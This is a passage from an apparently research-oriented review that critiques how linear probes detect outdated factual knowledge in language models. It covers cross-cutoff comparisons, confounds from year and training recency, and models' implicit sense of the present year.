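| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.30 | −0.74 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.23 | 0.29 | −0.87 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.20 | 0.52 | −0.79 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.13 |

The means for correctness and uncertainty point in strongly opposed directions, as expected if models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. The scores of their probes are also negatively correlated, at −0.13 to −0.40. But the cosine between the two probes' weights is at most 0.15. Since two related signals can have nearly perpendicular weights, we can't use the weight test to determine whether drift is related to either of them.

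Measured by the means, drift shifts the activations partly towards uncertainty and partly away from correctness in every model. A cosine of 0.60 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, not the 90 degrees implied by the table's original caption, which describes drift as orthogonal "under either method".

A small example shows how probes can be perpendicular when the signals overlap. Suppose activations consist of just two numbers. On average, drift raises the first by 2 and the second by 1, while uncertainty raises the first by 1 and the second by 2. The differences in means are $\delta_d = (2, 1)$ and $\delta_u = (1, 2)$, with a cosine of 0.8. Suppose also that within each class both numbers have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, so they tend to rise and fall together. The best linear classifier multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

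$$w_d = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_u = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The drift probe uses only the first number and the uncertainty probe only the second, so their weights are perpendicular. But uncertainty also raises the first number by 1, so it raises the drift score half as much as drift does.

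### Whether probes discard shared features

Elbadry and colleagues reply that features related to several labels dominate the differences in means. For example, an unfamiliar subject makes a model both more likely to be wrong and less certain. In their view, a regularised probe (one whose training penalises large weights) suppresses these shared features and recovers the direction specific to its label.

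This could happen, but the training doesn't require it. Training favours weights that predict the label, so a shared feature that predicts it well will normally keep its weight. The penalty mainly removes weights that contribute little. When several coordinates carry the same information, it also tends to keep one and drop the rest, so two probes could use different copies of one shared feature and still have perpendicular weights.

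Elbadry and colleagues cite three studies for their reply. The most relevant, *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses sparse autoencoders to look directly for shared features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. For Llama-3.1-8B, it turns 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features. It is trained to approximately rebuild the original vector from the few active features, which encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable concept.

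Patel and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice exam questions and measured the entropy of their probabilities over the four options. They labeled the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest entropy "uncertain". They identified uncertainty features by looking for those more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones, and incorrectness features by comparing confident wrong answers with confident correct ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, 700 features responded only to uncertainty, 255 only to incorrectness and 102 to both.

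They then set features to zero to see how Llama's answers changed. Suppressing a single uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points, while suppressing an incorrectness feature usually had almost no effect. Suppressing 55 of the shared features together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut entropy by three quarters. These differences are good evidence that the model does not represent correctness and uncertainty in exactly the same way.

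However, the study undermines the claim that a good probe discards shared features, because those features were the best predictors of correctness. Three of them, from one layer of Llama, predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.79, while the features specific to incorrectness performed near chance. A correctness probe that suppressed the shared features would have lost most of its predictive power.

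The incorrectness features may not be a distinct group. When Patel and colleagues split the answers at the median entropy instead of using the top and bottom quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their classification, and most of the others became shared. They also tested thousands of features at a 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the 255 could be false positives.

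Cho and colleagues' results don't support the reply either. If trained probes recovered a purer signal than differences in means, we might expect them to detect correctness better. But after Cho and colleagues reduced the activations to the few dimensions most related to correctness, a rule that compared distances to the two class means performed within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe. This test is indirect, because they compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so an unfamiliar subject could not shift one class more than the other.

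The third study has the same pattern as the drift results. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to predict how often it answered a question correctly and how much confidence it stated. The cosine between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer, but the cosine between the two difference-in-means directions reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it both solved the problem and rated its confidence. The relationship between two signals can therefore change with the prompt, even within one model.

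Like Elbadry and colleagues, Miao and Ungar infer separate signals from perpendicular weights without testing that inference. Their steering evidence is more informative. Adding or subtracting the confidence direction moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on trivia questions between 18% and 88%, so the model uses that direction. But when the model solved problems and rated its confidence in the same response, stronger steering also made its answers less accurate, so confidence and accuracy were not fully separate in use.

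Drift, correctness and uncertainty might all be related to whether the model can recall the fact at all. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) gave models unfinished statements about footballers, films, cities and songs. They trained linear probes to predict, before the model began its answer, whether it would recall the missing fact. The probes' average AUROC was about 0.90 on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

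Tamoyan and colleagues' labels combine correctness with confidence. They counted a fact as "known" if most of the words that decided its label were among the model's 500 most likely options, and as "forgotten" if most were in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary. For a changed fact, the label would also depend on the date of the answer key. Llama-2 would probably count as knowing the governor of Pennsylvania if the key listed Tom Wolf, but might not if it listed Josh Shapiro, although the model's activations would be the same in both cases. So a recall signal is not a drift signal, but a drift probe could rely on it, because a model is less likely to know the coaches of obscure clubs.

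### Information beyond correctness and uncertainty

Although the geometric tests are weak, the detection scores contain better evidence that a drift probe is not simply a correctness probe. Since all the drifted questions and most of the undrifted ones got wrong answers, we can estimate how well the probe separates the two among wrong answers only. If $p$ is the share of undrifted questions that the model answered correctly, then

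$$\text{AUROC} = p \times A_{\text{correct}} + (1 - p) \times A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the chance that a drifted question scores higher than an undrifted one with a correct answer, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for an undrifted one with a wrong answer. To be as unfavourable to the probe as possible, assume it always ranks drifted questions above correct answers, so that $A_{\text{correct}} = 1$. For Gemma-2-9B, which has the lowest AUROC and the largest share of correct answers, this gives

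$$A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0.825 - 0.24}{0.76} \approx 0.77$$

The estimates for the other five models are between 0.82 and 0.94. They are inexact because the shares of correct answers cover all years, while the AUROCs cover only later ones. But even if Gemma-2-9B had answered 40% of the later undrifted questions correctly, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ would still be 0.71. Detecting wrong answers can't explain these results, because all the answers in the comparison are wrong.

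The probe's scores for anachronisms, which are wrong answers to undrifted questions, also suggest that correctness has some influence, but less than drift. Anachronisms scored higher than correct answers, but the difference was only 6% to 37% as large as the gap between anachronisms and stale-recall answers.

Uncertainty in the model's output explains even less of the signal. Next-token entropy was near chance at detecting drift (0.52) even in Llama-2, where the differences in means for drift and uncertainty overlapped most. An internal uncertainty signal that the output probabilities don't reflect could still contribute. Comparing drifted and undrifted questions that the model answered wrongly and with similar entropy would test correctness and output uncertainty as explanations at the same time.

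Activations therefore carry information that helps predict drift and that isn't provided by an answer's correctness or the uncertainty of the model's output. The five tests don't establish the stronger claim that models have an independent internal axis for drift. Testing whether a model uses the signal separately, or at all, would require interventions.

Even the remaining claim does not identify the extra information. A probe that detected only the year or the kind of fact could also pass all five tests, so measuring how much the drift probe overlaps with probes for year and kind of fact would be more informative.

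## Comparing models with different cutoffs on the same questions

Comparing different models on the same question is one way to control for the year and the kind of fact. Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania after Llama-2's cutoff but before September 2023, the cutoff that Elbadry and colleagues assign to Mistral-7B. The drift label for "Who governed Pennsylvania in 2024?" is therefore yes for Llama-2 and no for Mistral. Both models receive the same question, so its wording alone can't explain a difference in the signals their activations carry about it.

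### The cross-cutoff test

In the first version of their study, Elbadry and colleagues ran this comparison on all 12 pairs of models with different cutoffs. For each pair, they gave both models identical prompts with questions about facts that changed between the two cutoffs. They scored each model's activations with that model's own drift probe and measured how often the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score.

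| Earlier cutoff | Later cutoff | Gap | Questions | Earlier model scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | 12 months | 618 | 99.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 15 months | 742 | 99.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | 21 months | 985 | 99.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | 21 months | 984 | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 months | 128 | 99.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | 9 months | 368 | 99.5% |
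| Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | 9 months | 368 | 98.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | 9 months | 361 | 98.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 months | 241 | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | 6 months | 240 | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | 6 months | 236 | 97.9% |

The paper's tables leave out the twelfth pair, Llama-2 and Gemma-2-2B. For seven of the pairs, they also give the rate of the opposite result, in which the later model's probe indicates drift and the earlier model's does not. That rate is at most 0.2%.

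Llama-2 is not responsible for the pattern. It appears in five of the 12 pairs, and the other seven range from 97.5% to 99.5%. Even Mistral and Llama-3.1, whose assigned cutoffs are only three months apart, come out in the expected order on 127 of 128 questions.

Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the test "rules out all input-level confounds simultaneously". They reason that the subject's familiarity, the kind of fact, the year and the fact's importance stay the same, so only the model's internal state varies. But familiarity can vary too, because one model may have been trained on far more text about a football club than another. The probe also differs between models, which is a more serious problem.

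### Two scorers that see only the year

Each probe learned from labels based on its own model's cutoff. The test uses questions labeled "yes" for the model with the earlier cutoff and "no" for the model with the later one. Any two scorers that reproduce their own labels well will therefore pass, whatever information they use.

Suppose we build two scorers that see only the year in the question. The "2022 scorer" learns from labels for a September 2022 cutoff, and the "2024 scorer" from labels for a June 2024 cutoff. Each gives a question the share of questions about that year that drifted under its own labels. The shares above zero are invented:

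| Year in the question | 2022 scorer | 2024 scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15% | 0% |
| 2024 | 45% | 0% |
| 2025 | 60% | 25% |

Some questions about 2023 drifted under the September 2022 cutoff, such as one about a coach who arrived in November 2022 and stayed through 2023. None drifted under the June 2024 cutoff, because anyone who held a post throughout 2023 had taken it before that date. The 2022 scorer therefore gives every 2023 question the higher score, without using any model's activations.

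The same holds for later years. Anyone who took office after June 2024 also took office after September 2022, so every question that drifted under the later cutoff also drifted under the earlier one. The 2022 scorer's share is therefore never lower, and it is higher for any year with at least one fact that changed between the cutoffs. Every year in the test has such a fact, so these two scorers would put the earlier cutoff first on 100% of the questions.

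This example shows that the test is not decisive, but it doesn't show that the drift probes follow a pure year rule, and one detail of their training makes that less likely. Elbadry and colleagues balanced the two classes by repeating examples from the smaller one, which raises a probe's scores most when few of its training questions have drifted. With the published counts for Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5, balancing would change the two 2025 scores from 60% and 25% to about 71% and 80%, reversing their order. Balanced year-only scorers would still be right on every question about 2023 and 2024, but might fail on later years. Whether they could match the probes depends on how many questions concern each year, which the paper doesn't report.

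### Overlap with the training questions

The comparison between Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5 uses 985 questions, but a fifth of the full dataset of 3,511 is only about 702. The comparison must therefore include questions from outside the held-out fifth of the facts, unless those facts had unusually many questions.

The overlap is probably much larger than this suggests. Llama-2 has 1,219 drifted questions and Qwen-2.5 has 263. Every question that drifted for Qwen-2.5 should also have drifted for Llama-2, so about 956 questions should have different labels for the two models. The test used 985, so it probably included nearly every such question in the dataset. A held-out set would have contained about 190 of them. The same subtraction gives 730 for Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, where the test used 742, and 720 for Llama-2 and Mistral, where it used 618. The numbers don't match exactly because the published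 counts leave out refusals and garbled answers, but all three tests used several times more questions than a held-out set would contain.

In the first version, Elbadry and colleagues do not say whether they held these questions out of probe training. If they didn't, the probes had trained on about four in five of them, and on those the labels alone could produce the expected order. Rerunning the comparison on only the held-out facts would show how much of the result remains.

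The paper also doesn't say whether the scores came from probes trained on all years or from those restricted to years after the cutoff. Qwen-2.5's restricted probe was trained only on questions about 2025 and 2026, so it could not have learned from its labels that 2023 is a safe year. If that probe still gave low scores to questions about 2023, the year-only explanation would be less plausible.

### The effect of a narrow gap

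The result for the pair of models with cutoffs three months apart is suspiciously good. A training label changes on a single day, but Pęzik and colleagues found that a model's knowledge can decline in stages, and web pages go on naming a former coach for months. A signal that tracked what each model had learned should therefore be less clear for facts that changed between September and December 2023 than for facts that changed within a 21-month period.

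The model with the earlier cutoff scored higher on 99.2% of the questions in both comparisons, even though one had a wider gap between cutoffs. This is more consistent with probes reproducing the dates in their labels than with probes detecting each model's knowledge. The evidence is limited because percentages this close to 100 leave little room for a wider gap to raise them. The three-month gap would also be wider if Mistral's real cutoff is earlier than the assigned one.

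Qwen-2.5's cutoff is uncertain. If its knowledge of these facts ends in late 2023, its answers about changes in early 2024 are as outdated as Llama-3.1's, but the two models' labels still differ. A high test score would then show that the probes had learned the wrong cutoff date.

### Checks with the existing data

The easiest check would be a text-only comparison. Researchers could train one text classifier on Llama-2's labels and another on Qwen-2.5's, then count how often the first gives the higher score on the same held-out questions. If it does so 98% of the time, the published result is no evidence about the models' internal states. A rate of only 70% would mean that the probes pick up something the text classifiers miss.

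Such a baseline also matters when testing whether models remember past economic outcomes. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) asked models whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above or below 2%, giving them only the date. Some of the models had training text that ended before most of the quarters, and one with a 2011 cutoff still had an AUROC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. It could not have known those outcomes, so the score must come from a general tendency to answer differently for different dates. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compare other models with models like this one instead of with the chance level of 0.5.

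As a second check, researchers could train two probes on Llama-2's activations, one with labels for the model's own cutoff of September 2022 and one with labels for June 2024, then compare the scores as before. Any difference would come from the labels, because the activations would be identical. If the probe with September 2022 labels scored higher about 99% of the time, the original result could have arisen without any difference between the models.

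The three pairs of models with the same cutoff would provide a further control. Qwen-2.5 and the two Gemma-2 models all have an assigned cutoff of June 2024, so their labels are the same for every question, and no model's probe should consistently score higher than another's. If one did score higher on nearly every question, the scores would not be comparable between models, and some of the differences in the main test could come from the scale of the scores alone.

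### One probe for two models

A stronger design would train a probe on the older model and apply it unchanged to the newer one. Because both models would share one probe, differences in training labels could not cause a difference in scores. The score for the question about Pennsylvania's governor in 2024 should fall in a model that had learned about Shapiro if the probe detects something about what the model has learned, and stay about the same if it depends only on the question.

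Using the same probe on two models works only if its direction represents the same thing in both. In separately trained models it usually doesn't, because the same concept can lie along different directions. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that ordinary linear probes performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models have the same number of layers and the same vector length.

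Their solution is to describe each activation by its distance from a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. They join a model's activations from all layers into one long vector $g(x)$ for a prompt $x$, and measure its angle to the vector for each anchor $a_i$:

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert g(a_i) \rVert}\right)$$

With 300 anchors, every model represents a prompt as 300 angles, and the $i$-th angle always refers to the same anchor. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore be applied to another's. Bakker and Louizos tested this on predicting answers to trivia questions, detecting unsafe responses and predicting whether a maths solution would be correct. On average, the transferred probes kept 85% to 99% of the above-chance AUROC achieved by probes trained directly on the target model.

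A transferred probe can fail even when the information is present. A transferred maths probe had an AUROC of 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. If a drift probe failed to transfer to a newer model, we therefore couldn't conclude that the newer model has no drift signal.

Probes transfer more easily between models that share a starting point. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests. He then applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each model and to a version trained on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROCs changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test. *Pre-training interventions, ex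 post facto* (2026) similarly applies a probe for true and false statements from an unmodified model to fine-tuned versions of that model.

A probe may transfer well between models because it responds to the wording of the prompts, which stays the same. To check for this, Tsatsos compared the probes with text-only classifiers. On prompts designed so that harmless requests also contained alarming words, the probes beat the best of these classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On a second set of prompts, the lead was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Good overall accuracy on a newer model would therefore not be enough to show that a drift probe responds to more than wording. Its scores would also have to drop for the specific facts that the newer model had learned.

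A newer model may also shift every score up or down, so the fall needs a comparison group. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be one frozen probe's scores on the older and newer models. The useful quantity is

$$D = \text{mean}(s_A - s_B)_{\text{changed between cutoffs}} - \text{mean}(s_A - s_B)_{\text{unchanged}}$$

where both groups contain the same kinds of fact and the same years. For a toy case, suppose the average score falls from 3 to 0 on coaches who changed between the cutoffs, and from −1 to −2 on coaches who stayed. Then $D = 3 - 1 = 2$. A probe that read only the question would give each question the same score in both models, for a $D$ of zero. Using matched years should also largely remove the effect of a model's implicit sense of the current year, which van Adrichem and colleagues found to track its training cutoff.

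### Models that differ only in their cutoff

A comparison of Llama-2 with Qwen-2.5 varies much more than the cutoff, even with a shared probe. The models come from different companies and differ in their training data and fine-tuning. They also split text into tokens differently, so the same prompt becomes a different token sequence for each model.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models, each from a different company, rate transcripts of corporate earnings calls from 2024. They describe a model's cutoff as "almost perfectly collinear" with its identity, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The models' ratings of the same transcripts had an average rank correlation of only 0.52. Differences in cutoff did not explain the disagreement, since the correlation between the gap in two models' cutoffs and their level of agreement was zero across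 the 21 pairs.

To isolate the effect of the cutoff, Boustanifar and Mansouri compared how DeepSeek and Qwen, the two models with cutoffs in 2024, rated calls before and after their own cutoffs. They used the other five models to remove changes that affected all the models over the year. DeepSeek's distance from the average rating rose by 0.020, about 4% of its usual size, and Qwen's did not change significantly. Researchers could use a similar test for drift, checking whether one model's scores rise for facts that changed just after its cutoff, relative to the scores for the same facts in models with much earlier or later cutoffs.

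Older models also tend to be weaker. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examines whether models do better on test questions that could have been in their training data. Among 69 models, those too old to have seen the questions were few and weak. On one set of maths problems, the estimated effect changed sign depending on how the analysis averaged the results. The estimate was stable only in a comparison where the older and newer models overlapped in ability. Similarly, a drift probe could be responding to Llama-2's weaker knowledge of football rather than to its earlier cutoff.

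The cleanest comparison would use models that share a design and training method and differ only in the date their training text ends. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve such models with 1.3 billion parameters and yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each trained from scratch in about 2,000 GPU hours. Another such family, ChronoGPT, has yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) extends it with versions whose fine-tuning also uses only text from before the cutoff. This prevents the models from seeing later news during fine-tuning, which is how Llama-2 may have seen news about Shapiro after its main training had ended.

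Arunkumar and colleagues used both families to test memory of economic growth. They compared consecutive models on outcomes published between the models' cutoffs, as in the cross-cutoff test, but did not train a separate probe for each model. The later model did better in two of five comparisons. Each comparison had only 16 to 20 questions, and the intervals for the difference in AUROC were 0.61 to 1.08 wide, so the results are compatible with a large effect or none.

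Drift research would not have the same shortage of questions. Elbadry and colleagues' dataset has 742 questions that separate cutoffs 15 months apart, and about 150 would remain if the comparison were limited to held-out facts. The models' small size is a bigger obstacle. Models with 1.3 billion parameters may recall even fewer coaches and chairpersons than Gemma-2-2B does, so a null result from them would be weak evidence about larger models.

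Models trained separately from scratch would also need anchors or some other way to share a probe. Researchers could instead continue training one larger model on each new year's text, saving a checkpoint after every year. Internal directions would probably differ less between these checkpoints than between separate models, so the same frozen probe might work throughout. Researchers could then compare the probe's score for the governor of Pennsylvania at a checkpoint trained on text up to 2022 with its score at a later one trained on text about Shapiro as governor. A second copy of the model, trained for just as long on more text from before 2023, would show how much of any change came from extra training alone.

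## Controlled experiments on how models register time

If researchers kept training one model on each new year's text, the newest facts would also be the ones it had learned last. A drift probe's score for the governor of Pennsylvania might then change just because the model had recently been trained on a lot of text about that office, even if the governor had not changed. This could happen only if activations carry some trace of when the model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for such a trace in *Fresh in Memory* by controlling the order of training.

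### Six groups of invented names

The researchers took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, on facts such as century of birth and occupation, and replaced each person's name with a random string such as "sjdhf". This kept the model from recognising anyone from its original training. They split the names into six groups of about 2,700 and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes through each.

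Next they gave the model questions of a kind it had not seen in fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and trained linear probes to tell which of two groups a name came from. They trained the probes on 80% of the names in each group and tested them on the other 20%, which the language model had seen but the probes had not. The table gives the accuracy Krasheninnikov and colleagues report for each pair of stages. Guessing would give 50%.

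| | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 52% | 59% | 71% | 84% | 91% |
| Stage 2 | | 53% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Stage 3 | | | 55% | 73% | 85% |
| Stage 4 | | | | 62% | 78% |
| Stage 5 | | | | | 62% |

The probes separated the first stage from the last well, but they were barely better than chance at separating the first from the second. Neighbouring stages were easier to tell apart when both were recent.

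The researchers also averaged the activations for each group and projected the six averages onto a plane. The averages fell nearly on a straight line, in the order of training. Four fine-tuning runs, each with its own names, gave roughly parallel lines, which suggests that the lines' shared direction already existed in the model before fine-tuning.

Accuracy dropped to 50% in three checks, as it should if the probes detect training order. In one, the model trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, so there was no order to detect. In the second, the probes read a model that had never trained on the names. In the third, the researchers shuffled the probes' labels. The effect also appeared in three small Qwen2.5 models and in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy was about 85%. With more natural names, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy was about 80%.

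### Recency, repetition and familiarity

To find out whether the direction tracks the first or the latest exposure, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one of the six groups again as a seventh stage. That group's average moved to the recent end of the line, so the latest exposure seems to count for more. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved its average further towards the recent end, so the amount of training matters too.

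Groups the model had not yet seen were at the opposite end of the line from the most recent group. A direction computed only from the difference between seen and unseen names also put the six stages in the right order, so recency and familiarity may be parts of one signal.

In another experiment, after the sixth stage, the researchers trained the model for 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together. Probes could still tell first-stage names from last-stage names with about 63% accuracy (60% for the natural names). Recency alone can't explain this, because the model had by then seen every name equally recently. The researchers suggest that nothing in training pushes the model to erase a leftover difference that doesn't interfere with its predictions.

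### Confidence and loss

Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model in two stages and trained probes to distinguish names seen in the early stage from those seen in the late one. A model is probably more confident about names it saw recently, so a probe could tell the stages apart by detecting confidence. To test this, they selected early and late names that matched on six statistics of the activations, including their overall size. In another version, they matched names on seven statistics of the model's output scores, including entropy. At most of the last ten token positions, probes trained on matched names did about as well as probes trained on equally many names chosen at random.

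Confidence seems to contribute a little. When the researchers sampled 20 continuations of each prompt and matched names on how much the continuations varied, accuracy fell by several percentage points at most positions, which is far too small a drop to explain the whole effect.

A short blog post, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, proposes a related explanation based on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. In the same model, Llama-3.2-1B, a linear map fitted to the activations predicted the score the model had given to the token it had just read. The map explained over 60% of the variance in that score in the second half of the layers, except the last. If the model predicts recently learned names better, a probe could use this information about prediction accuracy to tell the stages apart.

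The post doesn't test its explanation on the fine-tuned models, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that loss doesn't account for their result. Their closest control matched names on how uncertain the model had been at earlier tokens, which had almost no effect at most positions. However, the statistics they plot for this control are entropies and the probability of the likeliest token, not the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A model can be confident in a wrong prediction, so also matching names on that probability would test the post's explanation better.

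### When a fact was learned and whether it still holds

None of the facts in this experiment changed. If "sjdhf" stands for someone born in the first century BC, that is as true in the sixth stage as in the first. A probe that separates these stages with 91% accuracy therefore detects when the model learned about a name, and would not help find outdated answers.

How recently a model was trained on a fact can even conflict with how current the fact is. If a model's last training text were a history of the Roman Empire, facts about emperors would be at the recent end of the line, although they can't go out of date. If the text were a newspaper archive from 2018, Tom Wolf's governorship would move to the recent end, even though he had left office years earlier.

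This signal is also unlikely to track calendar time in ordinary training, because developers usually mix text from many years, and the probes failed when the model saw all the names mixed together from the start. Many models do train in a few broad stages followed by fine-tuning, which preserves some order, but these stages don't correspond to calendar years.

The signal is also weaker for individual facts than for names. In another test, every name appeared in both training stages but with different questions, such as birth in one and occupation in the other. Probes identified which stage a question came from with only about 60% accuracy, and mixed training removed even that signal. Stale answers resemble this case more than the main experiment. Text about Pennsylvania appeared throughout Llama-2's training, so the useful information would be when the model learned about the governor rather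 than about the state.

Learning recency is therefore a poor explanation for most of the drift probes' success. The recency signal is tied to a club or a state, so it should stay the same when only the year in the question changes. But the drift label for a single fact often switches from "no" to "yes" as the year gets later, so something else must explain the switch. Familiarity could still help a probe rank one club against another.

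Recency would be a bigger problem for an experiment that continues training on each new year's text. To control for it, the experiment could include unchanged facts that the new text mentions often. Text from 2023 names the governors of both Pennsylvania and Florida many times, but only Pennsylvania had a new one that year. If the drift score falls equally for both states, the cause is probably recent exposure.

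### The year at which the tense changes

A model can learn about calendar time from grammar even when its training text is in random order. People write "In 1960 there was" about the past and "In 2030 there will be" about the future. When a model is given "In [year] there" with successively later years, its next word therefore switches away from the past tense at some year, which is its implicit present year. In the 13 base models (models before fine-tuning) that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, this year was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff.

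That average is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models' cutoffs fall into two groups. Five models have a cutoff of September 2020 and the other eight have cutoffs in 2023, so guessing 2023 every time would give an average error of 1.15 years. Comparing the two groups gives better evidence. The models with 2020 cutoffs had implicit present years of 2019 or 2020, while those with 2023 cutoffs had implicit present years from 2021 to 2024.

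A comparison within single models also supports this. Developers trained OLMo2 on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, selected one. From the first stage to the second, the implicit present year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter version and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter version. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each verb followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training text. The counts alone gave a present year of 2020 for the first collection and 2024 for the second, so the models seem to have learned the present year from the verb tenses in their training text.

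Comparing models that differ only in their cutoff would show whether the implicit present moves one year at a time. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes 13 such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained on papers, patents and web text about science and technology. With only 149 million parameters, they would be of little use for questions about football coaches, but they predict hidden words, so researchers could hide the verb after a year and see which tense the models predict. Researchers could run the same test on ChronoGPT. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* tested ChronoGPT's yearly versions on US presidential elections, and the versions with cutoffs in 1999 and 2000 got none of the later elections right.

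### How a model separates past years from future ones

The direction that controls verb tense in OLMo2-7B, described earlier, is present in layers 4 to 22. Several controls by van Adrichem and colleagues show that it is specific:

| What the researchers swapped | Outputs with the intended tense |
|---|---|
| Values along a random direction | 14%, the share of pairs whose tense did not need to change |
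| Values along a direction found in an untrained copy of the model | 0% |
| Values from phrases such as "In summary there" | 0% in most layers, 46% at best |
| Values from four-digit numbers in sums, such as "4 - 3 + 1741 is" | Over 90% in five early layers, 35% by layer 22 |

The last row suggests that early layers treat any number that looks like a year as a year, and that only later layers distinguish dates from other numbers.

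The model's tense depends on the year given in the prompt rather than on knowledge of events. Van Adrichem and colleagues wrote 29 prompts that named an event without its year, such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028. Four versions of OLMo2 preferred the past tense throughout, even for future events.

The researchers also asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent Nobel Peace Prize winner. The base versions of OLMo2 gave the answer that was current at the 2023 cutoff 4% of the time and an older answer that had once been correct 81% of the time. The verb tenses used by the same two models implied present years of 2023 and 2024. A model's verb tenses can therefore be up to date even when the facts it recalls are years old, so accurate tenses are not evidence that a model can tell which of its facts are old.

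### The year a model states

A model's answer to "What year is it?" comes from a different source than its implicit present. Before fine-tuning, OLMo2's answers varied with the wording and averaged between 2011 and 2016. After fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses, both model sizes answered 2023 for every prompt that produced a year. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning examples, the stated year became 2223, but the implicit present stayed at 2022.

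They also switched off a few layers at a time at single tokens to find which parts of the network produce the stated year. The year token mattered most for verb tense. They found no consistent mechanism for the stated year, because the important tokens and layers changed with the wording of the question.

A system prompt changes a model's stated year more easily than its implicit present. The researchers gave OLMo2-1B the prompt "The current year is [target year]" for 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. In a version fine-tuned with prompts of this kind, the stated year matched the target 94.6% of the time, but the implicit present matched only 1.7% and stayed between 2019 and 2030. Larger models had a similar gap. For Qwen3.5-27B, the stated year matched every time and the implicit present matched 53% of the time, which was the best result among nine newer models.

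This might help explain why a date in the system prompt helped so little with the Vietnamese addresses that Phan and Nguyen tested. A model can repeat the date it was given and still process the question as if it were the date its training ended.

### A year beyond the model's present

A drift probe could use a model's implicit present without detecting anything about a particular fact. Suppose an older model's implicit present is 2022, a newer model's is 2025, and both models receive two questions about 2024. Ron DeSantis was governor of Florida from 2022 through 2025.

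| Question | Older model | Newer model | Did the answer change between 2022 and 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governed Pennsylvania in 2024? | Beyond its present | In its past | Yes |
| Who governed Florida in 2024? | Beyond its present | In its past | No |

A signal for "this year lies beyond my present" differs between the models, so it reflects each model's internal state and not just the prompt. But the signal is the same for Pennsylvania and Florida. The cross-cutoff test by Elbadry and colleagues includes only facts that changed between two models' cutoffs, so it has no unchanged facts like Florida's. Even if differences in the probes' training labels could not explain the test's result, each model's implicit present still could.

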